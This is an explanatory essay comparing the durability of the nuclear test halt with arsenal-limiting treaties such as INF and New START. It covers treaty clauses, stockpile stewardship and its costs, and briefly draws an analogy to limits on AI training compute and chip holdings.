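# Why the nuclear testing halt outlasted arsenal treaties, and what that implies for limits on AI training and hardware

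## Two kinds of nuclear limit and how long each has lasted

Governments have tried to limit nuclear weapons in two main ways, by banning test explosions and by capping the number of weapons a state may have. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force, yet none of the five major nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) has acknowledged a nuclear test since July 1996. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and New START of 2010 limited the arsenals of the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. Both entered into force, but the INF Treaty ended in August 2019 and New START in February 2026.

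### Tests, warheads and delivery vehicles

A nuclear test is the explosion of a nuclear device so that its makers can study the result. A test also shows other governments that a state has a working weapon. *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, kept by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, lists 2,056 tests by eight states since 1945, 528 of them in the atmosphere. According to the tally, the vast majority were carried out to develop weapons or to measure the effects of their blast and radiation. The busiest year was 1962, with 178 tests, and the testing states together carried out at least 14 in every year from 1961 to 1991.

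A warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes. A delivery vehicle is the missile or aircraft that carries it to a target. One ballistic missile can carry several warheads, so treaties usually count the two separately. Treaties also distinguish deployed warheads, which sit on missiles or stand ready for bombers, from warheads in storage. *Nukes Without Limits* (2026), from the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that by some estimates the United States could deploy another 1,900 warheads from storage within a decade.

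A test ban prohibits an act, so a state can comply by abstaining, with nothing to dismantle or count, and any breach happens at a particular time and place. An arsenal ceiling limits how many weapons a state holds at any time. That number changes as crews load, repair and retire missiles, and a state may have to get rid of weapons it already owns to comply. When New START took effect, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the United States declared 1,800 deployed warheads on 882 deployed missiles and bombers, well above the treaty's limits, and had seven years to come down to them. Russia declared 1,537 warheads on 521 missiles and bombers and was already below both limits.

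### What the three treaties provide

Article I of the CTBT bars each party from carrying out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). "Any other nuclear explosion" includes blasts for civil engineering, which the United States tried in the 1960s. *Trump's Nuclear Test Rhetoric and Reality* (Kimball, 2025) explains that the major nuclear powers take the ban to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off at least one more. Under this zero-yield standard, even a tiny nuclear explosion is a breach. Subcritical experiments, which stop short of such a reaction, remain lawful.

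The treaty also set up a network of more than 300 monitoring stations, which already operates. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by all 44 states listed in its Annex 2. Nine of those ratifications are missing, according to *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026). China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in effect (Russia withdrew its own in 2023), while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Support elsewhere is nearly universal. Tonga's ratification in the summer of 2026 brought the number of parties to 179, according to The Korea Times (*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

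The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. It covered the missiles and their launchers but not the warheads. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, and the treaty forbade them to build or flight-test any more.

New START covered strategic weapons, those with the range to strike the other side's homeland. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, according to the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control specialists. The two governments exchanged data, notified each other of changes and, before the Covid-19 pandemic, carried out eighteen inspections a year. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the treaty set out procedures in such detail that it allowed inspectors "two rolls of adhesive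 tape".

### The dates

The test dates below come from the Arms Control Association and match those in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Testing 101 Fact Sheet* (2022). The New START dates come from the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) and the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Ongoing periods are measured to 20 November 2026.

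| Event | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Last acknowledged test, Soviet Union (now Russia) | 24 October 1990 | 36 years |
| Last acknowledged test, United Kingdom | 26 November 1991 | 34 years 11 months |
| Last acknowledged test, United States | 23 September 1992 | 34 years 1 month |
| Last acknowledged test, France | 27 January 1996 | 30 years 9 months |
| Last acknowledged test, China | 29 July 1996 | 30 years 3 months |
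| Last acknowledged test, India | 13 May 1998 | 28 years 6 months |
| Last acknowledged test, Pakistan | 30 May 1998 | 28 years 5 months |
| Last acknowledged test, North Korea | 3 September 2017 | 9 years 2 months |
| CTBT opens for signature | 24 September 1996 | 30 years 1 month, never in force |
| INF Treaty in force | 1 June 1988 to 2 August 2019 | 31 years 2 months |
| New START in force | 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026 | 15 years |
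| New START's numerical limits in effect | 5 February 2018 to 5 February 2026 | 8 years |

Israel, which neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, does not appear because it has acknowledged no test.

Counted from China's last test, the testing halt is still about ten months shorter than the life of the INF Treaty, and it will match it at the end of September 2027 if it holds. It has outlasted the arsenal treaties in the sense that it is still in effect and they are not. For the United States and Russia, the two states that the INF Treaty bound at its end, the halt has already lasted longer than the treaty did, since neither has acknowledged a test for 34 years.

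Arsenal ceilings also look longer-lived when counted as a series. START I took effect in December 1994 and expired in December 2009. New START later replaced it, and a lesser 2002 treaty stayed in force through the gap between them. Washington and Moscow therefore had some treaty on strategic arms in force from December 1994 to February 2026, just over 31 years. Unlike START I, New START has had no successor.

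Moratoria, the pauses that governments announce on their own authority, have not always lasted either. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* records that Soviet tests resumed in August 1961 and American ones the month after. Under the moratorium Mikhail Gorbachev announced in 1985, the Soviet Union conducted no tests in 1986, but it conducted 23 in 1987. France announced a pause in April 1992, and in June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced eight more tests. Six had taken place when the series ended in January 1996, according to *Fifteenth anniversary of France's last nuclear test*, a page by the CTBTO, which runs the monitoring network. These three moratoria each ended within about three years. The present one has lasted thirty years,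 which cannot be explained only by its being a moratorium.

Since the CTBT opened for signature, India and Pakistan have carried out two nuclear tests each, in 1998, and North Korea has carried out six, between 2006 and 2017. That makes ten by the Arms Control Association's rules, which count several simultaneous explosions as one test. But Spaulding (2026), in *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone*, calculated that on 14 January 2026 the current interval became the longest without a nuclear explosion since the first one in 1945.

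### Legal life and observed life

A limit has a legal life, which is how long a treaty in force binds states to it, and an observed life, which is how long states keep to it, whether or not they are legally bound.

The CTBT has never entered into force, but the five major powers say they have observed it for the thirty years since it opened for signature. Older treaties restrict some tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty has forbidden tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water since October 1963, although France and China never joined it. Since December 1990, another treaty has capped American and Russian underground tests at 150 kilotons, the equivalent of 150,000 tons of TNT. Kimball also argues that the United States would break its duty as a signatory of the CTBT if it tested. But no treaty in force bans underground tests below the cap, which the major powers were still carrying out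 when they stopped testing.

The INF Treaty was in force for 31 years, but in 2014 the US government accused Russia of having tested a missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied. If the accusation was correct, the treaty remained in force for at least five years after Russia stopped complying with it.

New START is the most instructive of the three because its parties kept to its numerical limits after they had stopped applying most of its other provisions. Russia announced on 21 February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty, and it ended the data exchanges and refused inspections. President Vladimir Putin later said that Russia would still keep to the central limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The US government rejected the suspension as legally invalid, so in its view the treaty was in force for fifteen years, while Russia considers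 its own obligations to have stopped after twelve.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that successive State Department reports after the suspension found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. The report covering 2024 added that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of that time. Russia was already close to the limit in March 2022, when it had 1,474 deployed warheads, 76 fewer than allowed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. Without inspections the American assessment was an estimate, and a possible excess of a few warheads only slightly qualifies the claim that both sides observed the treaty until it expired.

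Whether they have done so since is harder to establish. In September 2025 Russia offered to go on respecting the limits after expiry. When asked on 17 February 2026 whether the two sides were quietly doing this, US Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw answered "I know of no such agreement", RFE/RL reported. Six months after the expiry the Russian daily Коммерсантъ, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), found that the two governments had agreed no limits and were holding no talks on any. In November Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without a timetable, but announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Neither side has announced exceeding the old limits, but without data exchanges outsiders have little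 evidence either way. The Council on Foreign Relations expects both to deploy somewhat more warheads in the coming years.

Legal life is easier to measure because treaties begin and end on known dates. Observed life is closer to what people want from a limit, but measuring it depends on what states admit and what others can detect.

### Two cautions about the comparison

The INF Treaty was an unusual arsenal ceiling because its limit was zero. A single missile of the banned type was a breach, so inspectors did not need to establish whether a state had 690 of them or 710. In that respect the treaty resembles a test ban more than it resembles New START, so its record is little evidence of how long numerical ceilings last. But it was also a flat prohibition, and its collapse weakens the simple explanation that the testing halt has survived because a flat prohibition is clear.

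The testing halt is a halt in acknowledged tests only. The US government alleges that Russia has carried out very small nuclear tests and that China carried out one in June 2020, and both deny it. If the allegations are true, the zero-yield standard has been observed for less than thirty years, although the halt in large explosions would still stand. The halt is also not secure. On 30 October 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. No nuclear explosion has followed. On 30 September 2026 NNSA, the agency that maintains US warheads, set off an underground blast in Nevada, but it used chemical explosive and was meant to improve detection of small nuclear explosions abroad (NNSA 2026).

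### The same choice for AI

Proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI) involve a similar choice between restricting an act and restricting what is held. A developer creates an AI model through a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until it performs well on its training data. The size of a run is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations by a computer. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, extra duties apply by default to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The largest runs use many thousands of AI chips, processors designed to do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Governments could forbid any single run above a set number of FLOP, as a test ban forbids an explosion. Or they could cap the number or total speed of the AI chips that a state, company or site may hold, as New START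 capped missiles and warheads. The question is which limit would last longer, and whether the nuclear record is any guide.

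## How treaty clauses let limits begin and end

Arms treaties set rules for when they take effect and how a state can leave. The CTBT's negotiators made the treaty very hard to bring into force. Either party could leave the INF Treaty with six months' notice, and New START had an end date that the parties could postpone only once.

### The 44-state rule

Under Article XIV of the CTBT, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states in its Annex 2 have ratified it. These states had nuclear power or research reactors when governments negotiated the treaty, according to *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will. The rule ensured that the ban would not bind some of these states while leaving others free,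 but it also let any one of them keep the treaty from taking effect. India blocked the text at the negotiating conference in August 1996 and made clear that it would not sign, so from the start the treaty could not take effect unless India changed its position.

Indonesia was the most recent of the 44 to ratify, in February 2012, according to Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021). That left eight ratifications missing, and Russia has since withdrawn its own, making nine. Article XIV's only remedy is a recurring conference where the ratifying states look for ways to speed up the treaty's entry into force, but they can do little more than appeal. In a declaration 29 years after the treaty opened for signature, published by Japan's Foreign Ministry, they regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress".

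The United States can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. President Bill Clinton submitted the CTBT in 1997, and the Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999. The vote was 51 to 48, with one senator voting "present", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), which left supporters 19 votes short. No president has asked the Senate to vote again.

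Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in June 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023. Moscow said it did so for parity with the United States, which had never ratified, and promised not to test as long as Washington refrained, according to *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026). The revocation ended Russia's formal commitment to a treaty that was not in force, but changed little in practice. The CTBTO certified the last of the 32 monitoring facilities on Russian territory in December 2023, a month after the revocation, and Russia still sends their data to Vienna, the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, told Коммерсантъ in autumn 2026.

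### What a signature commits a state to

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A nuclear explosion would defeat the purpose of a test ban. Floyd takes this view and counts all 188 signatories as already committed not to test. Kimball applies the same reasoning to the United States.

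It is debatable whether the duty still binds the United States. The Senate rejected the treaty, and in 2018 the first Trump administration announced that it would not seek ratification. A lawyer could argue that these actions made clear that the country does not intend to join. But no president has formally notified the United Nations that the country will not become a party, as the Bush administration did in 2002 for the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The United States has not ratified the Vienna Convention either, although its officials have long accepted much of it as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

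Article 18 also covers states that have ratified a treaty not yet in force, such as the United Kingdom and France with the CTBT. Their duty holds only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed". The CTBT has been delayed for thirty years, so on a literal reading, states that ratified it may have a weaker obligation than states that only signed. No court has ruled on this. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed and have no such duty.

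### The American law of 1992

In 1992 Congress also passed a national ban, the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell Amendment, which prohibited American underground tests after 30 September 1996. Under the amendment, if a foreign state tested after that date, "the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted". The last French and Chinese tests took place earlier in 1996, so they did not lift the ban. India tested in May 1998, so on the law's plain wording the ban lapsed after about twenty months.

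Since then no American statute has prohibited underground testing as such. The treaties that ban tests in the atmosphere and cap underground ones at 150 kilotons still apply. Below that cap, the remaining restraints are practical obstacles, the disputed duty of the United States as a signatory of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and presidential policy, which the nuclear posture reviews of 2018 and 2022 both restated.

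The main obstacle to resuming US tests is time. Since 1993 the official goal has been to be ready to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision, according to the Congressional Research Service. A 2012 study by the National Academies of Sciences found that environmental, health and safety rules cause more of that delay than the technical work does. The president can waive those rules by declaring a national emergency, though Congress could still refuse to fund a test. A president determined to test therefore faces delay and political resistance, but no clear legal barrier at home.

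Russia has tied its restraint to American conduct. Mikhail Ulyanov, its envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, said in November 2026 that nuclear-armed states must strictly observe their "voluntary national moratoria", and that if the United States or any other state tested, Russia would have to respond in proportion. According to The Korea Times, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, has warned that if one state resumes testing, others could follow. On paper, the American law also made restraint depend on what other states did, but the United States did not test when the law's exception took effect in 1998.

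### How the United States left the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty had no end date, but Article XV allowed either party to withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The withdrawing party had to give six months' notice and state what the events were. The other side could not contest the decision, because the clause left the judgement to the withdrawing party.

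President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would withdraw from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, citing a Russian missile that Washington considered illegal. On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. On 1 February 2019 the administration announced that it would suspend its obligations the next day and begin the six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia then suspended its obligations too. The treaty had no suspension clause, so Washington relied on the general rule that a serious breach by one party releases the other. In practice, the limit stopped binding either side in February, six months before the treaty ended on 2 August. On 18 August the United States flight-tested a ground-launched cruise missile to a range of more than 500 km, which the treaty would have forbidden.

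American law makes it much harder to enter a treaty than to leave one. Joining requires the votes of 67 senators if all 100 are present, but Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty without a Senate vote.

The CTBT has almost the same exit clause as the INF Treaty. Article IX gives it unlimited duration and lets a party withdraw with six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. If the CTBT had entered into force, Washington or Moscow could have left it the way Washington left the INF Treaty.

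### New START's fixed term

New START had a ten-year term from February 2011, and the parties could extend it once, by up to five years. Either side could withdraw with three months' notice, but neither did.

The United States and Russia almost missed the chance to extend New START. In late 2020 the first Trump administration offered a short extension on condition that Russia accept a freeze on warheads and new verification measures, and Russia refused, according to the Federation of American Scientists. President Joe Biden agreed to the full five years shortly after taking office, and the extension took effect two days before the treaty would have expired. It did not need a new Senate vote. The treaty allowed only one extension, so any further one would have required a new agreement.

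Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, although the text provided for withdrawal but not for suspension. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026), issued on the day the treaty expired, justified the suspension under general treaty law, alleging a "material breach" by the United States. The ministry cited American missile defence and what it called the Biden administration's extremely hostile policy. When Russia suspended the treaty, Putin also set political conditions for resuming it, including an end to American support for Ukraine. The treaty's procedures could not settle such grievances, which had little to do with how either side was counting missiles.

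When Russia ended the data exchanges, it also stopped giving notice of missile tests, a senior Russian diplomat said the following month (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). Russia still promised advance notice of intercontinental missile launches, which a separate 1988 agreement requires. Washington withheld its own data in response. From then on, the numerical limits rested on Russia's announcement and a matching American one. For Russia, the limits had in effect already become a moratorium.

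### The ceilings since February 2026

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the central limits for a year after expiry if the United States did the same and did not upset the strategic balance. The offer included no verification. Trump told a reporter it "sounds like a good idea to me", but his government never replied formally.

When New START expired on 5 February 2026, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The Russian Foreign Ministry declared that the parties were "no longer bound by any obligations or symmetrical declarations". Six days later, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia was nonetheless observing a moratorium on exceeding the limits, but "only as long as the United States does not exceed the above limits" (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The two Russian statements are compatible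 because Russia considered itself legally free but chose restraint for the time being.

The two sides may have come close to an informal understanding. Axios reported that their negotiators had discussed a six-month one in Abu Dhabi. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described it as a reported handshake deal "not to do anything drastic" while talks continued. Less than two weeks later, Yeaw denied knowing of any agreement. Even if there was one, it expired in August without a replacement.

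The United States has kept the option of deploying more nuclear weapons. The day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said the country had warheads in reserve that it could deploy if the president ordered it. To comply with the treaty, the US Navy had converted four missile tubes on each ballistic missile submarine to non-nuclear status. Congress had already provided $62 million in July 2025 towards reopening them, work that could begin in March 2026. The Federation of American Scientists expects this to take several months, if not years, and to meet significant internal opposition.

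Other increases would be quicker. The federation estimates that the United States could load hundreds of weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, but adding a realistic 400 to 500 warheads to submarine missiles would take many months because each submarine would have to return to port. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Nine months without a known increase is therefore some evidence of restraint, but not strong evidence, because the slower changes would barely have begun to show.

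In October 2026 Peskov called the absence of a treaty framework extremely dangerous and said the two sides needed to resume talks soon, according to Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026). The Shenzhen summit a month later produced a declaration but no treaty framework, and Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, The Korea Times reported. In 2025 Putin had offered to keep to the limits for a year, which would end in February 2027. Lavrov's pledge has no end date, but it lasts only as long as Russia judges that the United States is within the limits.

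### Does a limit last longer without an expiry date?

These histories suggest that the testing halt has outlasted New START partly because it needs no renewal. New START's limits would continue only if governments acted, and they lapsed in February 2026 after Washington left an offer unanswered. The testing halt continues even when governments are indifferent to it, and one that dislikes it must visibly decide to end it. The halt has also survived the US Senate's rejection of the test ban treaty and Russia's revocation of its ratification, either of which would have done far more damage to a treaty that needed both countries to ratify it.

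New START's expiry date explains when that treaty ended, but expiry dates explain less about the other cases. The INF Treaty had no expiry date and still collapsed. Treaties can also last despite having an exit clause. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allows withdrawal on only three months' notice, and no party has ever withdrawn.

A moratorium is also easier to leave than a treaty because a state can end it without notice. A party to the INF Treaty, by contrast, had to give its reasons in writing and wait six months, which gave the other side time to change course. Trump ordered a return to testing in October 2025 by public announcement, and a year later Washington had still not made clear whether that meant nuclear explosions, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. The earlier moratoria were just as easy to leave, and none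 lasted long.

A better argument for the unratified treaty is that it gave governments a harmless way to protest. In 2023, Russia could retaliate for the American failure to ratify by revoking its own ratification, while still conducting no tests and keeping its monitoring stations running. When it retaliated under New START the same year, it cut off inspections and data that the United States relied on. This is an inference from only two cases, and Russia may simply not have wanted to test.

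Like the testing halt, the expired ceilings now rest on unilateral statements, with no treaty in force. If that legal form were what preserves a limit, the ceilings should last too. This is only a rough test, and after nine months it is too early to tell.

### Inspections and disputes

The CTBT is also weaker because it has not entered into force. Besides the monitoring network, it provides for consultation between states, on-site inspections and confidence-building measures. Floyd puts the network's worldwide detection threshold at an explosion equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT. The treaty bans smaller explosions too, and the other measures matter most for those. In autumn 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, but real inspections cannot take place until the treaty enters into force.

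The treaty's dispute procedures are also unavailable. They would let a 51-member Executive Council examine an accusation and ask the accused state to put matters right, and states could agree to take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Without these procedures, nobody can settle the American accusation that China tested secretly in 2020, and it remains available as a reason to resume testing. Floyd said in February 2026 that the monitoring data alone could not establish the cause of the seismic events in question, and that the mechanisms for addressing such claims were not yet available, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

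Yet such procedures did not save the arsenal treaties. INF Treaty inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, well before the missile dispute began. The two sides took that dispute to the treaty's commission in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve it. New START also had inspections and a commission. Russia stopped admitting inspectors in August 2022 and then put off a meeting of the commission, and in January 2023 the United States declared both actions violations.

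## How simulation and laboratory experiments made the testing halt cheap

The small military sacrifice that compliance requires may explain more about the testing halt than its legal form does. A state that stops testing loses a source of knowledge about its weapons but keeps the weapons. The United States has replaced most of that knowledge through stockpile stewardship, which uses inspections, laboratory experiments and computer simulation to keep warheads in service. Its laboratory directors and commanders have therefore had no pressing reason to ask for a test. Stewardship does, however, cost billions of dollars a year.

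### What has to keep working

A modern warhead explodes in two stages. In the first, called the primary, conventional explosives squeeze a shell of plutonium, the pit, until it sustains a chain reaction. The primary's energy then compresses the fusion fuel in the secondary, which supplies most of the energy of a large weapon. If the primary produces too little energy, the secondary fails completely, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*.

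Most primaries also contain a little tritium gas, a form of hydrogen that boosts the chain reaction. Half of the tritium decays in about twelve years, so technicians replace it on a schedule. They can replace explosives and electronics too. Replacing pits is harder, because the plant that mass-produced them closed in 1989. As the plutonium in a pit decays, the radiation damages the surrounding metal, although some of that damage reverses on its own.

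Weapons engineers have confidence in a warhead when its margin is well above the uncertainty. The margin is the amount by which the warhead's expected performance exceeds the minimum it needs to work, and the uncertainty is the possible error in that estimate. Ageing reduces the margin and better data reduce the uncertainty, so the laboratories can restore confidence by refurbishing a warhead or by understanding it better. A pit reaches the end of its life when ageing has reduced the weapon's margin by an unacceptable amount.

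### Stewardship step by step

President Clinton set the policy in 1993, a year after the last American test. The first step is surveillance. Each year, technicians take at least one weapon of every type through the Pantex plant in Texas, inspect its components and sample its materials, according to Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director 'absolutely confident in the stockpile'* (2025). Sandia, one of the three US weapons laboratories, also has a centrifuge that applies acceleration, spin, vibration and shock together, because hardware reacts differently to them in combination. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, told senators in May 2026 that the agency conducts more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year on the stockpile, according to the Russian state news agency TASS.

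Other experiments study plutonium itself. In subcritical experiments, scientists use chemical explosives to shock plutonium in an underground laboratory in Nevada while instruments record how the metal moves. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States had carried out 34 of these experiments by May 2024, and NNSA officials plan three a year by the end of the decade. It is disputed whether every state keeps its experiments subcritical. *JASPER Collaboration Hits Nuclear Bullseye*, a laboratory press release on EIN Presswire, describes a gas gun in Nevada that fires projectiles into plutonium targets about the size of a dime. At Los Alamos, X-ray machines photograph the implosion of mock primaries in which another heavy metal replaces the plutonium.

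Fusion lasers reproduce some of the conditions of a nuclear explosion. The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 laser beams at a target containing a tiny capsule of fusion fuel. In April 2025 it produced a record 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, according to the NNSA head's *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026). That is about the energy of two kilograms of TNT, but released at temperatures and pressures typical of a nuclear explosion.

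Computer models combine these measurements with the record of past tests. Physicists can run a code on a design that the United States tested before the halt, compare the calculated yield with the measured one and correct the code. They then apply it to an aged or refurbished warhead of the same design. NNSA's largest computer, El Capitan, can perform up to 1.8 quintillion calculations per second. A state with few past tests could buy similar machines but would still have less data to check its codes against. Even after more than 1,000 American tests, much about the science of nuclear weapons remains unknown or imperfectly understood, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON on the Physics of Nuclear Weapons*.

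When parts wear out, NNSA rebuilds the warhead in a life-extension programme, usually keeping the nuclear components close to the tested design. In December 2025 it finished upgrading the W88, a submarine missile warhead, and expects to complete the first refurbished W80-4 cruise missile warhead in 2027.

The last step is an annual assessment, which Congress wrote into law in 2002. The directors of the three laboratories and the commander of US nuclear forces assess the safety, reliability and performance of the weapons for the president and Congress. They also judge whether a nuclear test would help resolve any problem. At Sandia, three independent teams make their own assessments before the director signs. According to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear risks, the responsible officials have certified every year since 1996 that the country has no technical or military need to test.

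The assessment was part of a political bargain. When Clinton endorsed a zero-yield treaty in 1995, he said he would be prepared, in consultation with Congress, to withdraw from it if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify a warhead type that the deterrent depended on. This gave supporters of testing an official way to resume it if the laboratories found a reason to. The laboratories have not found one, so a president who wanted to test on technical grounds would have to contradict his own advisers.

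### What the substitute costs

For the 2027 financial year, NNSA requested $27.4 billion for all its weapons work. Congress had provided $19.3 billion for 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*. Most of this money goes to producing and maintaining warheads and building new factories, which the United States would need to do even if it tested. The budget line that best approximates the cost of doing without tests is research, technology and engineering, at $4.6 billion. It includes $1.5 billion for experiments and assessment, $914 million for fusion and $910 million for computing, but also $499 million for developing new weapons quickly, so it somewhat overstates the cost of replacing tests.

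One instrumented underground test would also cost several hundred million dollars, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*. The government could prepare a simple test without full instruments sooner. A *Morning Briefing* (2025) from the trade newsletter Exchange Monitor puts the preparation time at six to ten months, while the Arms Control Association estimates at least 18. Another *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported that the 2027 budget request contained no separate item for nuclear testing.

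The substitute also needs upkeep. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, it relies on skilled staff and specialised facilities, many of them decades old. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, warned in 2009 that unstable programmes and a poorer working environment were endangering the necessary expertise. If Congress let the programme decay, the case for testing would strengthen even if no warhead had changed.

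### What outside reviews found

Stewardship was still unproven in 1999, and doubts about it were central to the Senate debate that ended in the CTBT's rejection. Several reviews have since assessed its claims. A 2012 study by the US National Academies concluded that very small nuclear tests would add little to the programme's advanced tools for maintaining the American stockpile.

JASON, which has examined plutonium most closely, concluded in 2006 that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reports that a two-page JASON assessment in 2019 was more cautious and urged the government to re-establish pit production "expeditiously".

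The newest review is JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (March 2026). Tests before 2010 had shown no deterioration relevant to weapons performance, but later work on old and artificially aged plutonium began to show some effects. JASON judged that the plutonium in the stockpile was ageing slowly and that the changes "do not call into question present weapons performance". The unclassified summary gives no new lifetime estimate, and NNSA has withheld the full report. Updated assessments for each weapon are due by 2030. JASON wants NNSA to start experiments at a new subcritical facility by then if possible, and by 2035 at the latest, but construction has fallen behind. JASON also recommended a capacity to make pits, in case ageing becomes a problem.

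NNSA plans to produce at least 80 pits a year. Dylan Spaulding, in a statement in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), argued that these pits are for new warheads, since existing warheads do not need them. JASON did not go that far, because it supported production as insurance, but its findings undercut any claim that ageing plutonium makes a nuclear test urgent. If a pit did deteriorate, a government with a working factory could replace it without a nuclear test.

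### Other countries' substitutes

When Chirac resumed testing in 1995, he said one reason was to gather the data France needed for simulation. France dismantled its Pacific test site after those tests. Its substitutes for testing now include the Laser Mégajoule near Bordeaux and an X-ray facility at Valduc that it shares with Britain under a 2010 treaty.

Britain had carried out all its underground tests jointly with the United States in Nevada, so the American halt ended British testing regardless of what the British government wanted. A tower for Icecap, a joint test that was nearly ready in 1992, still stands there. British scientists now use a laser at Aldermaston, and they took part in subcritical experiments in Nevada in 2002 and 2006.

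Less is public about Russia and China. Russia conducts subcritical experiments at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. Western specialists generally believe that it remanufactures warheads more often instead of extending their lives for decades, so it relies less on predictions of how they age. China has large fusion lasers at Mianyang and remains active at its old test site, Lop Nur. Both countries declare a moratorium on tests without defining what they count as a test, according to an analysis by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. Neither publishes anything comparable to the American assessments. We can therefore only infer that they give up little by not testing, mainly from the fact that neither has openly resumed.

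Stewardship can be only part of the explanation. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, and Congress imposed the American moratorium before stewardship existed. India and Pakistan have not tested since 1998, though they have very little test data. Stewardship better explains why the United States did not resume testing long after the Cold War ended, when relations with Russia had soured.

### Who would gain from new tests

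The halt preserves a large American lead in knowledge gained from nuclear tests. The United States has carried out 1,030 tests, or 1,054 including its 24 joint tests with Britain, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 45 by China.

The main strategic argument American opponents of testing make is that renewed testing would allow Russia and China to catch up with the United States, which has more test data and better computational tools. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, made this argument in November 2025. He accepted that the United States could learn from tests but told The New York Times, in *Trump’s Talk of Nuclear Tests Recalls Fears of the Cold War*, that "we have much more to lose". *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*, from AFSA, the American diplomats' association, makes the same comparison and concludes that the United States has the least to gain of any nuclear-armed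 state.

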